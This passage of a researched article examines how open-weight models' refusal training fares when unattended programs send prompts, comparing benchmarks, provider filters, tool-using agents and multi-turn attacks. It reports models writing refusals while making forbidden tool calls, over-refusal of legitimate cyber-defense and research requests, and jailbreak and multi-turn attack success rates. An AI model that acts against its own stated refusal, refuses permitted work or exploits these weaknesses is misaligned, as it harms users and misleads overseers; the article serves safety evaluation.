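# Safety training in open-weight models when an unattended program issues the prompts

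## What safety training is and what a program changes

An open-weight model is a language model whose weights anyone can download and run on their own hardware. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns input text into output text. OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all released such models. Some need only modest hardware, such as the smaller of the two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which runs in 16 gigabytes of memory. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) explains that a copy on someone's own computer works without an internet connection and that its developer cannot see the requests. The developer also cannot withdraw the copy.

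Developers typically give open-weight models safety training, which teaches a model to decline or redirect harmful requests. A refusal is a reply in which the model itself declines. The training examples mostly look like a person chatting with an assistant, but many real requests do not. An unattended program is software that sends prompts and acts on the replies with no person reading them at the time, and it may run on a machine that the model's developer does not control. How much of the trained behaviour remains in that setting has to be measured, but the measurements are hard to interpret without knowing what a model receives when a program sends it a request.

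### How a model learns to refuse

Training begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Developers then fine-tune the model on example conversations, a small share of which are safety examples. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of models with public training data, lists 2,253,916 examples for the first fine-tuning stage of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Of these, 86,224, or about 4%, come from three safety collections, and mathematics and code make up most of the rest. The Olmo team used another model, DeepSeek R1, to write the reasoning and answers for the safety prompts. The 4% figure covers only this stage, and two more training stages follow.

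OpenAI trained gpt-oss with a method it calls deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. OpenAI wanted the model to refuse requests for content such as illicit advice, resist jailbreaks (prompts crafted to get around a refusal) and prioritize the deployer's instructions over the user's.

Refusing a request is different from lacking the knowledge to answer it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered harmful material out of the gpt-oss pre-training data, with a focus on hazardous biosecurity knowledge, and cut several biology datasets by about half. Knowledge that a model never acquired is missing no matter who asks or how. A refusal is a learned response to a kind of text, so it can change when the text changes. Researchers therefore report a refusal rate, the share of a stated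 set of prompts that a model refuses under stated conditions. They also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless or legitimate requests.

### One request, from message list to reply

The gpt-oss model card shows the whole path in a harmless example. The calling software starts with a list of messages, each with a role and content. The system message gives the model's name, its knowledge cutoff and the date, and sets reasoning effort to low. (A system prompt is generally a set of instructions that the deployer places before the user's message.) The developer message requests a friendly tone and declares one function for looking up a city's current weather. The user message is a question about the weather in San Francisco.

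A chat template, which is a set of markers, then turns the list into a single text. According to Hugging Face's *Advanced Usage and Customizing Your Chat Templates*, the template is stored in the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into pieces. In the gpt-oss format, each message gets an opening marker, the name of its role, the content and a closing marker. The text ends with one more opening marker and the word "assistant", which cue the model to reply.

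The tokenizer converts this text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, each with a number from a vocabulary of 201,088 entries. The model computes a probability for every possible next token. The serving stack is the software that loads the model, formats prompts, generates text and returns it. It picks one token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* notes that all such models, chat-trained or not, "continue a sequence of tokens".

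In the weather example the continuation begins with a short note that a function is necessary. Then comes a function call with the city as its argument. The model has looked nothing up at this point. It has produced text in a format that a program can parse, and the program has to run the function, add the result to the list as a new message and send everything through the template again. (The function name in the card's sample call does not quite match the name in the declaration, so a program that looked it up literally would find no such function.)

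The "user" label doesn't establish who wrote a prompt, because the calling software attaches it to the text. A person who types a question and a script that inserts the same question from a file produce the same tokens, which give the same probabilities for the reply under the same settings. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank conflicting instructions by role, with system above developer and developer above user, but whoever assembles the text also writes the role labels. A program can therefore make a difference only through the text it sends, how it runs the model, or what it does with the output.

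### Refusing in words and avoiding harm in action

How the program handles the output matters most when the output contains a tool call. An agent is a model run in a loop by a program that carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results. Such a system can refuse a request in writing and still cause harm.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured how often they do. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched sets: a request in plain chat, a version with tools available, and a version with tools and more pressing wording. Twenty fixed rules checked each tool call for forbidden actions, such as asking for protected data. For every model they took the set $T_R$ of harmful requests that it had refused in chat and computed

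$$\Delta = \frac{|\{t \in T_R : \text{the matched run with tools made an unsafe call}\}|}{|T_R|}$$

A model that seldom refuses in chat therefore cannot raise or lower its score that way. The results for five open-weight models, with tools available and ordinary wording, were these:

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those with an unsafe call once tools were available |
|---|---|---|
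| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% |

Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B have similar results in chat, but their results with tools differ by more than a factor of two. Command R's low figure needs some care because the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Only the tool versions name specific tools, so the gap between chat and tool results reflects the change in wording as well as the presence of tools. The rules also flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs, too few to explain gaps this large.

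A model can refuse and act in the same reply. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven open-weight models a single tool that fetches a web page, together with 296 harmful requests and a relevant page for each. When the models called the tool for a harmful request, they also wrote a refusal 33.6% of the time. Mistral-7B called the tool on only 7.8% of the requests, which would make it look like the safest of the seven if only calls were counted. But on 59.5% of the requests, it gave a harmful answer from what it already knew, without calling the tool. Refusal training on text carries over partly to tool calls. In three cases where the model kept its ordinary use of tools, further training on plain-text refusals reduced harmful calls but did not eliminate them.

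Closed models can also refuse in writing while attempting the forbidden call. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found that when the system prompt encouraged tool use, 211 of 266 written refusals by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came with an attempt at the forbidden call. In a chat window, somebody would at least read the refusal, but an unattended program that looks only for tool calls will discard it and execute the call.

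### Three places where a request can stop

The access path is everything between the requester and the weights, including any filters a provider adds. On a commercial service, an input filter (a separate classifier that examines the prompt) can block a request, the model itself can refuse it, or an output filter can withhold text the model has already generated. All three may look like the same refusal to the requester.

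Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, counted refusals by the input filter separately from refusals by the model itself for six commercial models. The study mainly tests whether a model that has just refused a large request becomes more likely to grant a smaller one. To find suitable requests, Jordan sent each model 7,664 prompts from ten public test suites in August 2026. Each was a cold request, meaning the first and only turn of its conversation. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the input filter blocked 794 prompts and the model itself refused 790, so 50.1% of the refusals came from the filter. The test suites had labelled 517 of the 794 blocked prompts harmless.

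The even split applies to one product. On the same prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol had 146 blocks, two Gemini models had 38 and 19, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini had none. There were only four recorded output-filter events across nearly 46,000 conversations. Jordan's input-filter category also includes blocks that arrive during generation, so some of the 794 blocks may have cut off a reply already in progress.

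The boundary between the filters is hard to see from outside. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports 305 refusals on one medical test. Of these, 266 contained no text, as one would expect from a block before generation, while the other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning that the service blocked anyway. In *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), prompts to Claude Fable 5.1 drew no refusals when they gave forty digits in compact form and 44% refusals when they put spaces between the same digits, which points to a decision made on the prompt.

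Such filters can dominate a benchmark's results. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles inside stories, a content filter blocked 585 of 600 attempts on Claude Fable 5.1, and the 14 answers that got through scored between 0.91 and 1.00. The same benchmark recorded no filter blocks for the Qwen, GLM, MiniMax and Kimi models it tested.

Downloaded weights include the model's trained refusals but not the provider's filters, which are separate software on its servers. OpenAI warns in the gpt-oss card that deployers may need to add safeguards to match the protections around its hosted models. A company that rents out access to an open-weight model can add filters, but when a program runs the model on a private machine, the only filters are those the machine's owner has installed, quite possibly none. A refusal rate from a commercial service is therefore weak evidence of how the weights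 behave by themselves, unless someone has separated the effects of the model and the filters, as Jordan did.

Anyone who holds the weights can also edit them to remove refusals. Michigan Public reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models edited by one popular method. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) gives researchers a way to study what edited models will do, which is a different question from how unmodified weights respond to a program.

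### Four kinds of unattended program

In the simplest case, batch labelling, a program works through a list of items and asks a model to label or rate each one. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a study of bias in which open-weight models supplied the ratings, a text filter flagged 67 replies in one dataset as possible refusals. Hand coding confirmed 63, all from Llama 3.1. Gemma 3 and Mistral had one flagged reply each, and neither was a refusal. With hosted models, the provider's content controls can also prevent labelling. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), Anthropic's service returned no usable label for 5 of 100 items for this reason.

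A research pipeline chains several such steps, feeding the output of one model to the next. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, built one to produce safety-training data in many languages, with the open-weight Gemma-4-31B-IT as generator and other models as judges. Their design had to account for refusals, because well-aligned models often refuse even to translate harmful prompts, although the translations would help make other models safer. Refusal rates depend heavily on the model. In the automated biosecurity screening of *BioFirewall* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 refused 94 of 200 items, including 37 harmless ones, while Qwen3-next-80b refused none of 200 and DeepSeek-v4-flash none of 141. These counts may include blocks by a provider's filters as well as the models' own refusals.

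A scheduled agent starts at a set time or when an event, such as a file arriving, triggers it, and then acts through tools. It usually runs for many steps and may keep a memory between them. Gupta and colleagues tested a model with tools but no memory or planning, so their percentages describe a single decision rather than a long task.

Some malware, which is software written to do harm, may call a language model as it runs. To use an open-weight model, it needs either a machine with enough memory to hold the weights or a server elsewhere that will answer its requests. The model's developer hopes the model will refuse these requests. In labelling and research work, however, most refusals block legitimate tasks, even though the model can receive quite similar text in both situations.

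### What may differ from a chat

Because the model receives only text, a chat and an unattended program differ for it in a few concrete ways, which an experimenter can vary one at a time.

- The conversation. A chat builds up over several turns, while a program often sends a cold request and starts afresh for the next item.
- The system prompt. A chat product supplies one that its operator has written and tested. A program may supply its own, or leave it out.
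- The chat template. A program that assembles the prompt text itself can omit or misplace markers, and Hugging Face warns that the wrong ones make a chat model perform drastically worse; they can affect refusals too.
- Generation settings. The operator of a local model chooses how randomly the serving stack picks among likely tokens. With gpt-oss the operator also sets the reasoning level, by a keyword in the system prompt.
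- The number of attempts. A person who gets a refusal may give up or rephrase. A loop can resend the same prompt at almost no cost, and Jordan found that a prompt refused once does not always draw a refusal again.
- A reader for the reply. Without one, a refusal is a string that the program may recognise, misfile or ignore. A provider's block tells the program even less: during the tests for *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5's safety filter returned a refusal code with no reason attached, and the researchers could not investigate the cause any further.

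None of these is unique to programs. A person can also open a chat with a single blunt question, and a program can hold a long conversation under a careful system prompt. The software that runs a refusal benchmark is itself an unattended program. It sends thousands of requests with no earlier conversation and has another model judge the replies.

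## Refusal rates measured by automated tests

Most published refusal rates already measure how often models refuse prompts from unattended programs, because refusal benchmarks are such programs. Researchers rarely run comparison trials in which people pursue the same goals with the same model. Without those trials, a refusal rate of 30% does not show whether a person would be refused more or less often.

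A test arm with human users would be informative if it gave people the goal behind each prompt and let them word the request themselves, ask follow-up questions and react to a refusal. If they pasted in the benchmark's own prompts, they would only reproduce the script's result. None of the tests below has such an arm, but they do show how particular models respond when a program sends the prompts, as long as one knows what stood between the program and the weights.

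### Prompts, trials and judges

A refusal rate applies only to the prompts used to measure it, so neither of the following figures is a general rate for Llama models. Llama-3.1-70B refused 76% of the harmful chat requests that Gupta and colleagues wrote, while its close successor, Llama 3.3 70B, refused 0.1% of the biology prompts described below.

The researchers then fix the model version, the system prompt and the generation settings. They send each prompt several times, because sampling can produce a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. With $N$ prompts and $K$ trials of each,

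$$\text{refusal rate} = \frac{\text{replies labelled as refusals}}{N \times K}$$

More trials give a steadier estimate for each prompt, but they add no new requests. Fifteen prompts with five trials each yield 75 replies that cover only 15 requests.

A judge labels each reply. The simplest judge is a program that searches the text for phrases such as "I can't help with that". This method can pick up refusals that have nothing to do with safety. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), 103 of the 166 refusals that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced in the first round of data collection gave the length of the text as the reason. The method can also miss refusals that take another form. In the same study, DeepSeek's refusals were ordinary sentences for English prompts but an error code for Chinese prompts.

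Some researchers deliberately count a provider's block as a refusal. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) includes an example in which Microsoft's Azure content filter stopped a prompt before OpenAI's o4-mini could generate anything. The example is labeled "refuse", with a flag that identifies the filter.

Instead of a phrase list, a test can use another language model to read each reply and label it. This method handles unusual wording better and can recognise a reply that helps only in part. It also makes mistakes, one of them large enough to change a model's apparent refusal rate from 15% to 93%.

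### A benchmark of biology prompts

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) is the widest recent comparison of refusals on identical prompts. It has 141 prompts about computational protein design, arranged in 47 triples that each apply the same task to three different target proteins. The benign version concerns a human protein with no biosecurity flag. The borderline version concerns a protein from an organism that requires a high-containment laboratory or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority pathogen. The dual-use version concerns a toxin, or a protein from an organism under the strictest US controls. If a model answers the benign version but refuses the dual-use one, the change of target must have caused the refusal.

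In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues sent every prompt five times to each of 19 models, using one short system prompt that introduced the model as a computational biology assistant. Six requests timed out, leaving 13,389 replies, or about 705 per model. For most of the 19 models, three judge models labelled each reply, and the majority label was used. A reply counted as a refusal if it declined outright or deflected to a different task.

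The table gives results for the most relevant open-weight models, with two closed models for comparison. The last column covers a separate set of 15 prompts that any well-trained model should refuse.

| Model | Weights | Benign | Dual-use | All 141 prompts | Should-refuse controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | open | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | closed | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% | 100% |
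| Grok 4.20 | closed | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | open | 2.6% | 8.9% | 4.7% | 48.0% |
| GLM-5 | open | 0.4% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 73.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | open | 0.4% | 6.8% | 2.7% | 89.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | open | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | open | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | open | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 14.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | open | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 1.3% |

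Llama's 0.1% refusal rate amounts to one refusal in about 705 replies. This is less alarming than it looks, because many of the prompts, including all the benign ones, describe legitimate research, and even the dual-use prompts keep a research purpose. For instance, designing a molecule that binds to a toxin could be a step towards a treatment, so answering such a prompt isn't clearly a failure.

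The 15 controls are a better test of failure. Each is a request for practical help with increasing some harmful property, with no defensive, diagnostic or medical purpose. Weidener and colleagues withhold the texts. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused one of 75 attempts. With so few prompts, the true rate could be as high as about 7%, but that is still very low for requests of this kind. Nemotron, also an open-weight model, refused 67 of 75, and Kimi K2.6 refused all 75, so having open weights does not by itself predict whether a model refuses.

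Refusal counts also don't capture partial help. DeepSeek R1 never refused dual-use prompts, but 36.2% of its replies omitted or hedged substantial parts of the task, as did 32.8% of Nemotron's. Llama answered 98.3% of these prompts in full. Partial answers could range from harmless background to a full procedure with a disclaimer, and the judges did not assess how useful they would be to someone with bad intentions.

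The scoring has been fairly reliable. A phrase list replaced the judges for the controls, and the two agreed on 97.3% of a sample of 150 replies. Scoring was less reliable in a smaller follow-up on system prompts. One substitute judge gave the label "unresponsive" to 58.1% of the replies it read, although many contained long technical answers. In one condition, DeepSeek R1's refusal rate was 93.3% if those labels counted as refusals and 15.0% if they did not. Weidener and colleagues noticed the fault and used the lower figure.

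All these requests went to services hosted by Anthropic, Amazon (Bedrock), or OpenRouter, which passes requests on to various hosts. Nobody ran the open-weight models on a local server. Every Claude refusal on the controls came back as a filter block, so Weidener and colleagues attribute Anthropic's high rates to its access path as a whole and make no claim about the weights.

A host's filter can add refusals to those of an open-weight model but can't remove any. If Llama refused one prompt in 705 through a hosted service, the model alone probably refuses about as rarely, assuming that the host ran the weights faithfully. A high rate from a hosted service, such as Kimi's 94.6%, could come from the model, a filter or both.

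### Telling harmful requests from harmless ones

A high refusal rate can mean that a model recognises danger, or that it refuses nearly everything. Youden's J, a measure that comes from medical testing, separates the two possibilities:

$$J = r_{\text{harmful}} - r_{\text{benign}}$$

Here $r_{\text{harmful}}$ is the refusal rate on harmful prompts and $r_{\text{benign}}$ the rate on benign ones. J is 1 for a model that refuses every harmful prompt and no benign prompt. It is 0 for a model that refuses both kinds equally often, and negative for one that refuses benign prompts more often.

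In an invented example, two models each receive 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. Model A refuses 90 of the harmful prompts and 60 of the benign ones, so its overall refusal rate is 75% and its J is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. Model B refuses 70 harmful prompts and 5 benign ones. Its overall refusal rate is only 37.5%, but it distinguishes harmful prompts from benign ones better, with a J of 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65.

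Whether B is also the better model depends on who sends the requests. Suppose a labelling program sends 10,000 items, of which 10 are harmful. Model A would refuse about 5,994 harmless items and 9 harmful ones, and model B about 500 harmless items and 7 harmful ones, so few people would choose A for that job. But if the program is malware and every request is harmful, refusals of harmless requests are irrelevant, and A refuses 90% of requests while B refuses 70%. J gives both kinds of error equal weight, which doesn't exactly suit either case.

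In the biology benchmark, Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, although it ranked only seventh by refusal rate. Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate but a J of 0.038. Llama's J was similar, at 0.004, even though Kimi refused nearly everything and Llama almost nothing, so J is hard to interpret without the two rates it is calculated from. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 both refused every dual-use prompt, but benign refusals rose from 32.9% in Opus 4.5 to 76.6% in Opus 4.7, which lowered J from 0.671 to 0.234.

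Nemotron's J also depends on which prompts make up the harmful set. It is 0.064 with the dual-use prompts and 0.889 with the 15 controls. Nemotron evidently refuses most requests whose harmful aim is explicit, but its refusals vary little with the protein target when the task looks like ordinary research. An unattended program whose requests don't mention a harmful aim would more often get the responses seen with the dual-use prompts.

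### Prompts in the words of human users

Refusal research rarely uses prompts that people typed while doing a job. For *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues collected 2,390 single-turn conversations from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams of students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request had a legitimate purpose, so every refusal is an over-refusal. Llama 3.3 70B refused 6.6% of the requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%.

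These rates are not directly comparable with those from the biology benchmark. Campbell and colleagues identified refusals by pattern matching and counted generic advice without practical detail as well as outright denials. GPT-4o and Claude are available only as hosted services. The main text does not identify the server that ran Llama, so it is unclear whether Llama's 6.6% rate describes the weights alone.

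The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of prompts without them. The words themselves may not be the cause, since keywords for attacks and authorization alone predicted refusals little better than chance. Embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a prompt's meaning, predicted them much better. The models seem to refuse prompts that resemble harmful requests overall, and anyone trying to understand an attack necessarily writes such prompts. The models refused 43.8% of requests for system hardening (closing off weak points before an attacker finds them) and 34.3% of those for malware analysis, but none for log analysis.

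The models refused 21.8% of prompts that said the work was authorized, compared with 11.6% of the rest. That comparison could be misleading, because students may have mentioned their authorization mainly when the request was sensitive. But when Campbell and colleagues removed the statements from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%, which is better evidence that the statements themselves raised refusals. The published breakdowns by wording and task combine the three models, so they don't show how strongly either factor affects Llama's refusals.

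The study is roughly the closest the literature has to a human comparison group, but it doesn't include a script that pursues the same defensive goals in its own wording. Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals would hurt autonomous defenders more than human ones, because an agent may fail where a person could rephrase the request. This remains a prediction, since their data contain no agents.

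The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organization that combats antisemitism, tested 17 open models for its report *The Safety Divide*. Its researchers wrote ten prompts about antisemitic claims, weapons and similar subjects, as a malicious but not very technical user might. They ran each prompt ten times on each model, for 1,700 replies in total. ADL combined refusals, evasive disclaimers and harmful content into a "guardrail score" out of 100. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored highest with 84 and Google's Gemma-3 lowest with 57. Phi-4 also had the highest refusal rate among the ranked open models, 63%, compared with 82% for the closed GPT-4o. A prompt about untraceable guns and silencers produced harmful content in 68% of replies.

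The scores are less reliable than the individual results. ADL used a keyword list, with some human review, to flag harmful content, but a reply that warns against a weapon may contain the same words as one that explains how to get it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 99 because it refused nearly everything, so ADL left it out of most of the results. GPT-5 scored 75, compared with 94 for the older GPT-4o, perhaps partly because OpenAI designed it to give safe partial answers where GPT-4o would refuse.

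ADL sent the prompts through each model's programming interface, which could mean a hosted service or server software on the tester's own machine. The report doesn't include system prompts or sampling settings, and ADL describes the work as exploratory. The results show that a script could get harmful replies from popular open models with fairly ordinary wording, but they can't establish how much of the difference between Phi-4 and Gemma-3 comes from the weights.

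### Government tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has more often run the weights itself. Its most useful recent test of refusals is in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese open-weight model. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and of DeepSeek's models and ran them on its own cloud servers. It did not query the developers' services, and it warns that results from those services might differ, especially for safeguards. It also tested the safeguards of GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without added filters, as they would run on a private machine.

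GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 single-turn requests for help with cyberattacks, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Each request stated a malicious or unauthorized purpose. The model refused none of the ten agent tasks that asked it to develop working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). These tasks lacked overtly malicious wording, and CAISI concludes that the safeguards don't fully prevent help with attacks when such wording is absent. The two tests also differ in length and tool use, so wording may not fully explain the difference in refusals.

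In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test but much more often than the US ones. By design, the closed US models ran with the filters that the public gets, while GLM-5.2 ran without any. The test therefore fairly compares what users would encounter, but it doesn't isolate the effect of safety training.

CAISI's dedicated reports on DeepSeek and Kimi contain less about refusals than one might expect:

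- In May 2026 CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it ran on its own cloud hardware. The report covers capability and cost and gives no refusal rates.
- In December 2025 CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking. It measured capability and political censorship, with no test of harmful requests.
- In July 2026 CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute evaluated Kimi K3, four days before the date by which its developer, Moonshot AI, planned to release the weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not specify whether the tests used a hosted service or an early copy of the weights.

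UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The evaluators switched off the provider-level safeguards of the closed US models to measure their full capability, so the test cannot be used to compare those models' refusals with K3's.

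In an older evaluation from September 2025, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for US reference models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the models ran from local weights, which can be true only of the open-weight ones. The US models in the evaluation included gpt-oss, whose weights are also open. Because the 94% was measured with a jailbreak, a program that sends the same requests plainly might well meet more refusals.

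### The same model with and without a filter

Comparisons between hosted models and released weights have mostly measured capability, according to *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026). The clearest comparison of refusals is in the safety appendix of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), where DeepSeek tested two of its own models with and without the "risk control system" used in its official service. After each turn, the system compares the user's message with a list of sensitive keywords. If a keyword matches, DeepSeek-V3 reviews the exchange against written standards, and the system may then retract it.

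DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of risk and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. GPT-4o sorted the replies into unsafe answers, rejections and safe answers, where a safe answer engages with the question and points out the risk. DeepSeek repeated the test with jailbreak text added to the questions. The shares of safe answers below are calculated from the other two columns.

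| Model and test | Unsafe | Rejected | Safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% | 69.2% |
| R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 27.3% | 64.2% |
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 8.1% | 74.3% |
| V3 with risk control | 5.3% | 25.4% | 69.3% |
| R1 alone, jailbreaks | 85.9% | 1.9% | 12.2% |
| R1 with risk control, jailbreaks | 4.3% | 87.3% | 8.4% |

Removing the risk control from the complete R1 system eliminates about four-fifths of its rejections on plain questions. The risk control cut unsafe answers by 16.7 percentage points and raised rejections by 21.7, so about 5 points of the added rejections seem to have replaced safe answers. V3 shows the same 5-point loss. Under jailbreaks, nearly all the protection came from outside the model. Someone who saw the official service reject almost every jailbreak would therefore greatly overestimate how well a downloaded copy of R1 resists them.

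DeepSeek ran this test on its own models with its own questions, and R1 dates from January 2025, so an outside replication on a current model would be stronger evidence. Still, the company had little reason to exaggerate how much its models depend on the filter, and it advises anyone offering R1 as a service to install a similar one.

The size of the gap also depends on the benchmark. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, R1's safety score rose from 35.0% without risk control to 89.3% with it. DeepSeek attributes the low score mainly to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. Obtaining song lyrics is a minor concern in malware, so the 35.0% score overstates the danger of malware using the model.

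The more recent *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Moonshot's own service, which had its filter active, with a copy of the official weights that another company, Together, hosted without a filter. Moonshot's service refused 98% of unsafe prompts and 70% of benign ones, while the unfiltered copy refused 86.5% and 4%, respectively. Youden's J, the refusal rate for unsafe prompts minus the rate for benign ones, was therefore 0.28 with the filter and 0.825 without it.

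Agarwal also switched off the model's reasoning for the unfiltered copy, so the filter was not the only difference. The filter is still the most likely explanation for the benign refusals, since Moonshot's service returned empty replies to most of the benign prompts. One person carried out the audit, and its list of runs gives different summary figures for this test, so the percentages are best treated as approximate. Both copies ran on hosted services. Even so, 86.5% is a substantial refusal rate for weights without a filter, and it seems inconsistent with the government finding that K3's safeguards did not stop offensive cyber work. Much of the difference is probably due to the prompts, since Agarwal used single questions, many of them openly unsafe, while the government evaluators gave K3 long technical tasks.

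The K3 audit also casts doubt on the highest figure in the biology benchmark. Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of benign prompts there, but Weidener and colleagues counted filtered replies as refusals. If Moonshot's service filtered K2.6 as heavily as it later filtered K3, many of those refusals may have come from the filter rather than the weights. CAISI's biology test also supports this explanation. Its Chinese comparison models, which appear to have included Kimi K2.6, ran without added filters and answered sensitive questions more often than GLM-5.2 did, whereas in the biology benchmark Kimi refused more than any Claude model. The two tests used different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive. The 141 biology prompts are public, so anyone with enough hardware could run them on Kimi K2.6 without a filter to check.

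## Requests without a conversation or a known requester

Most refusal benchmarks send each request cold, with no earlier conversation, so they do not measure whether one would have changed the answer. A cold request gives the model less text to work from, without earlier questions that might hint at a purpose or earlier replies that might set a pattern for the next one. Whether this makes a refusal more likely depends on what the missing conversation would have contained.

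### What earlier turns change

Jordan measured the effect of one harmless earlier turn as a control in the door-in-the-face experiment, which used nine closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each of the 60 requests asked for a negative opinion about real institutions, such as which airline has the worst safety culture. Each model received every request ten times with no earlier turn and ten times after answering a neutral factual question about the same kind of institution. Jordan counted a reply as compliance only if two judge models from other companies both labelled it that way.

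The warm-up lowered compliance on all nine models. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 29.8% to 0.3%, GPT-5 mini from 46.0% to 11.5%, and GPT-5.6 sol from 58.8% to 41.0%. The pooled drop was 17.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Seven of the nine drops were statistically significant on their own. The other two were for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8, which complied with fewer than 7% of the cold requests, so their compliance could not fall by much.

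Taken at face value, this result means that a program that makes a request with no prior conversation gets more compliance than a person who chats first. But all the models were closed, and all the requests were for contentious opinions. The experiment also does not isolate a cause. Perhaps a factual first answer sets a tone that makes a bare opinion less likely, in which case the result would have little bearing on requests for dangerous instructions.

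Some evidence supports that narrower reading. Jordan repeated the comparison with benchmark prompts that six of the models refused only some of the time. Refused benchmark prompts mostly asked for something usable, such as instructions or code, and with these the warm-up either had no effect or slightly raised compliance. Jordan left the most harmful prompts out of this comparison. Nobody has yet tested how a harmless first turn affects dangerous requests to open-weight models.

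An earlier refusal had a more consistent effect on the benchmark prompts. Every model with at least 20 prompts in the comparison complied less often when it had just refused an unrelated request. If a labelling program sends a long list of items in one conversation, one refusal could therefore lead to others. Starting a new conversation for each item would avoid this. Jordan also cites Singhania and colleagues (2025), who found that the success rate of multi-turn attacks fell from 54.7% to 6.6% when the model's first reply was a refusal. This is only a correlation, since the requests a model refuses immediately may be the ones it resists best anyway.

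Longer conversations can also weaken refusals. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) describes Cisco's automated tests of eight open-weight models, in which one model acted as the attacker and another judged the replies. On average, single-turn attacks succeeded 13.11% of the time and multi-turn attacks 64.21%. Each model's multi-turn rate was 1.7 to 8.5 times its single-turn rate.

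Cisco's results are compatible with Jordan's because the earlier turns had different purposes. Jordan's warm-up was a neutral question, while Cisco's attacker used the whole conversation to steer the model towards a harmful reply and could adapt to each answer. A longer conversation also gives an attacker more chances to succeed. Cisco's single-turn prompts were jailbreak attempts, so 13.11% is not the success rate of a plain request with no earlier conversation. Chang and colleagues warn that the judge model makes errors and that repeating the tests might give different results, but the gap between 13% and 64% is too large for ordinary judging errors to explain. Cisco also has a commercial interest in the findings, because it sells a product that protects against such attacks.

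Cisco's attacker was itself an unattended program. A simple script that sends cold requests gives up the approach that worked best in these tests, while a more elaborate one can use it. (Splitting a harmful goal across separate requests is a different tactic, because no single conversation then contains the whole goal.)

### Requests posed as data processing

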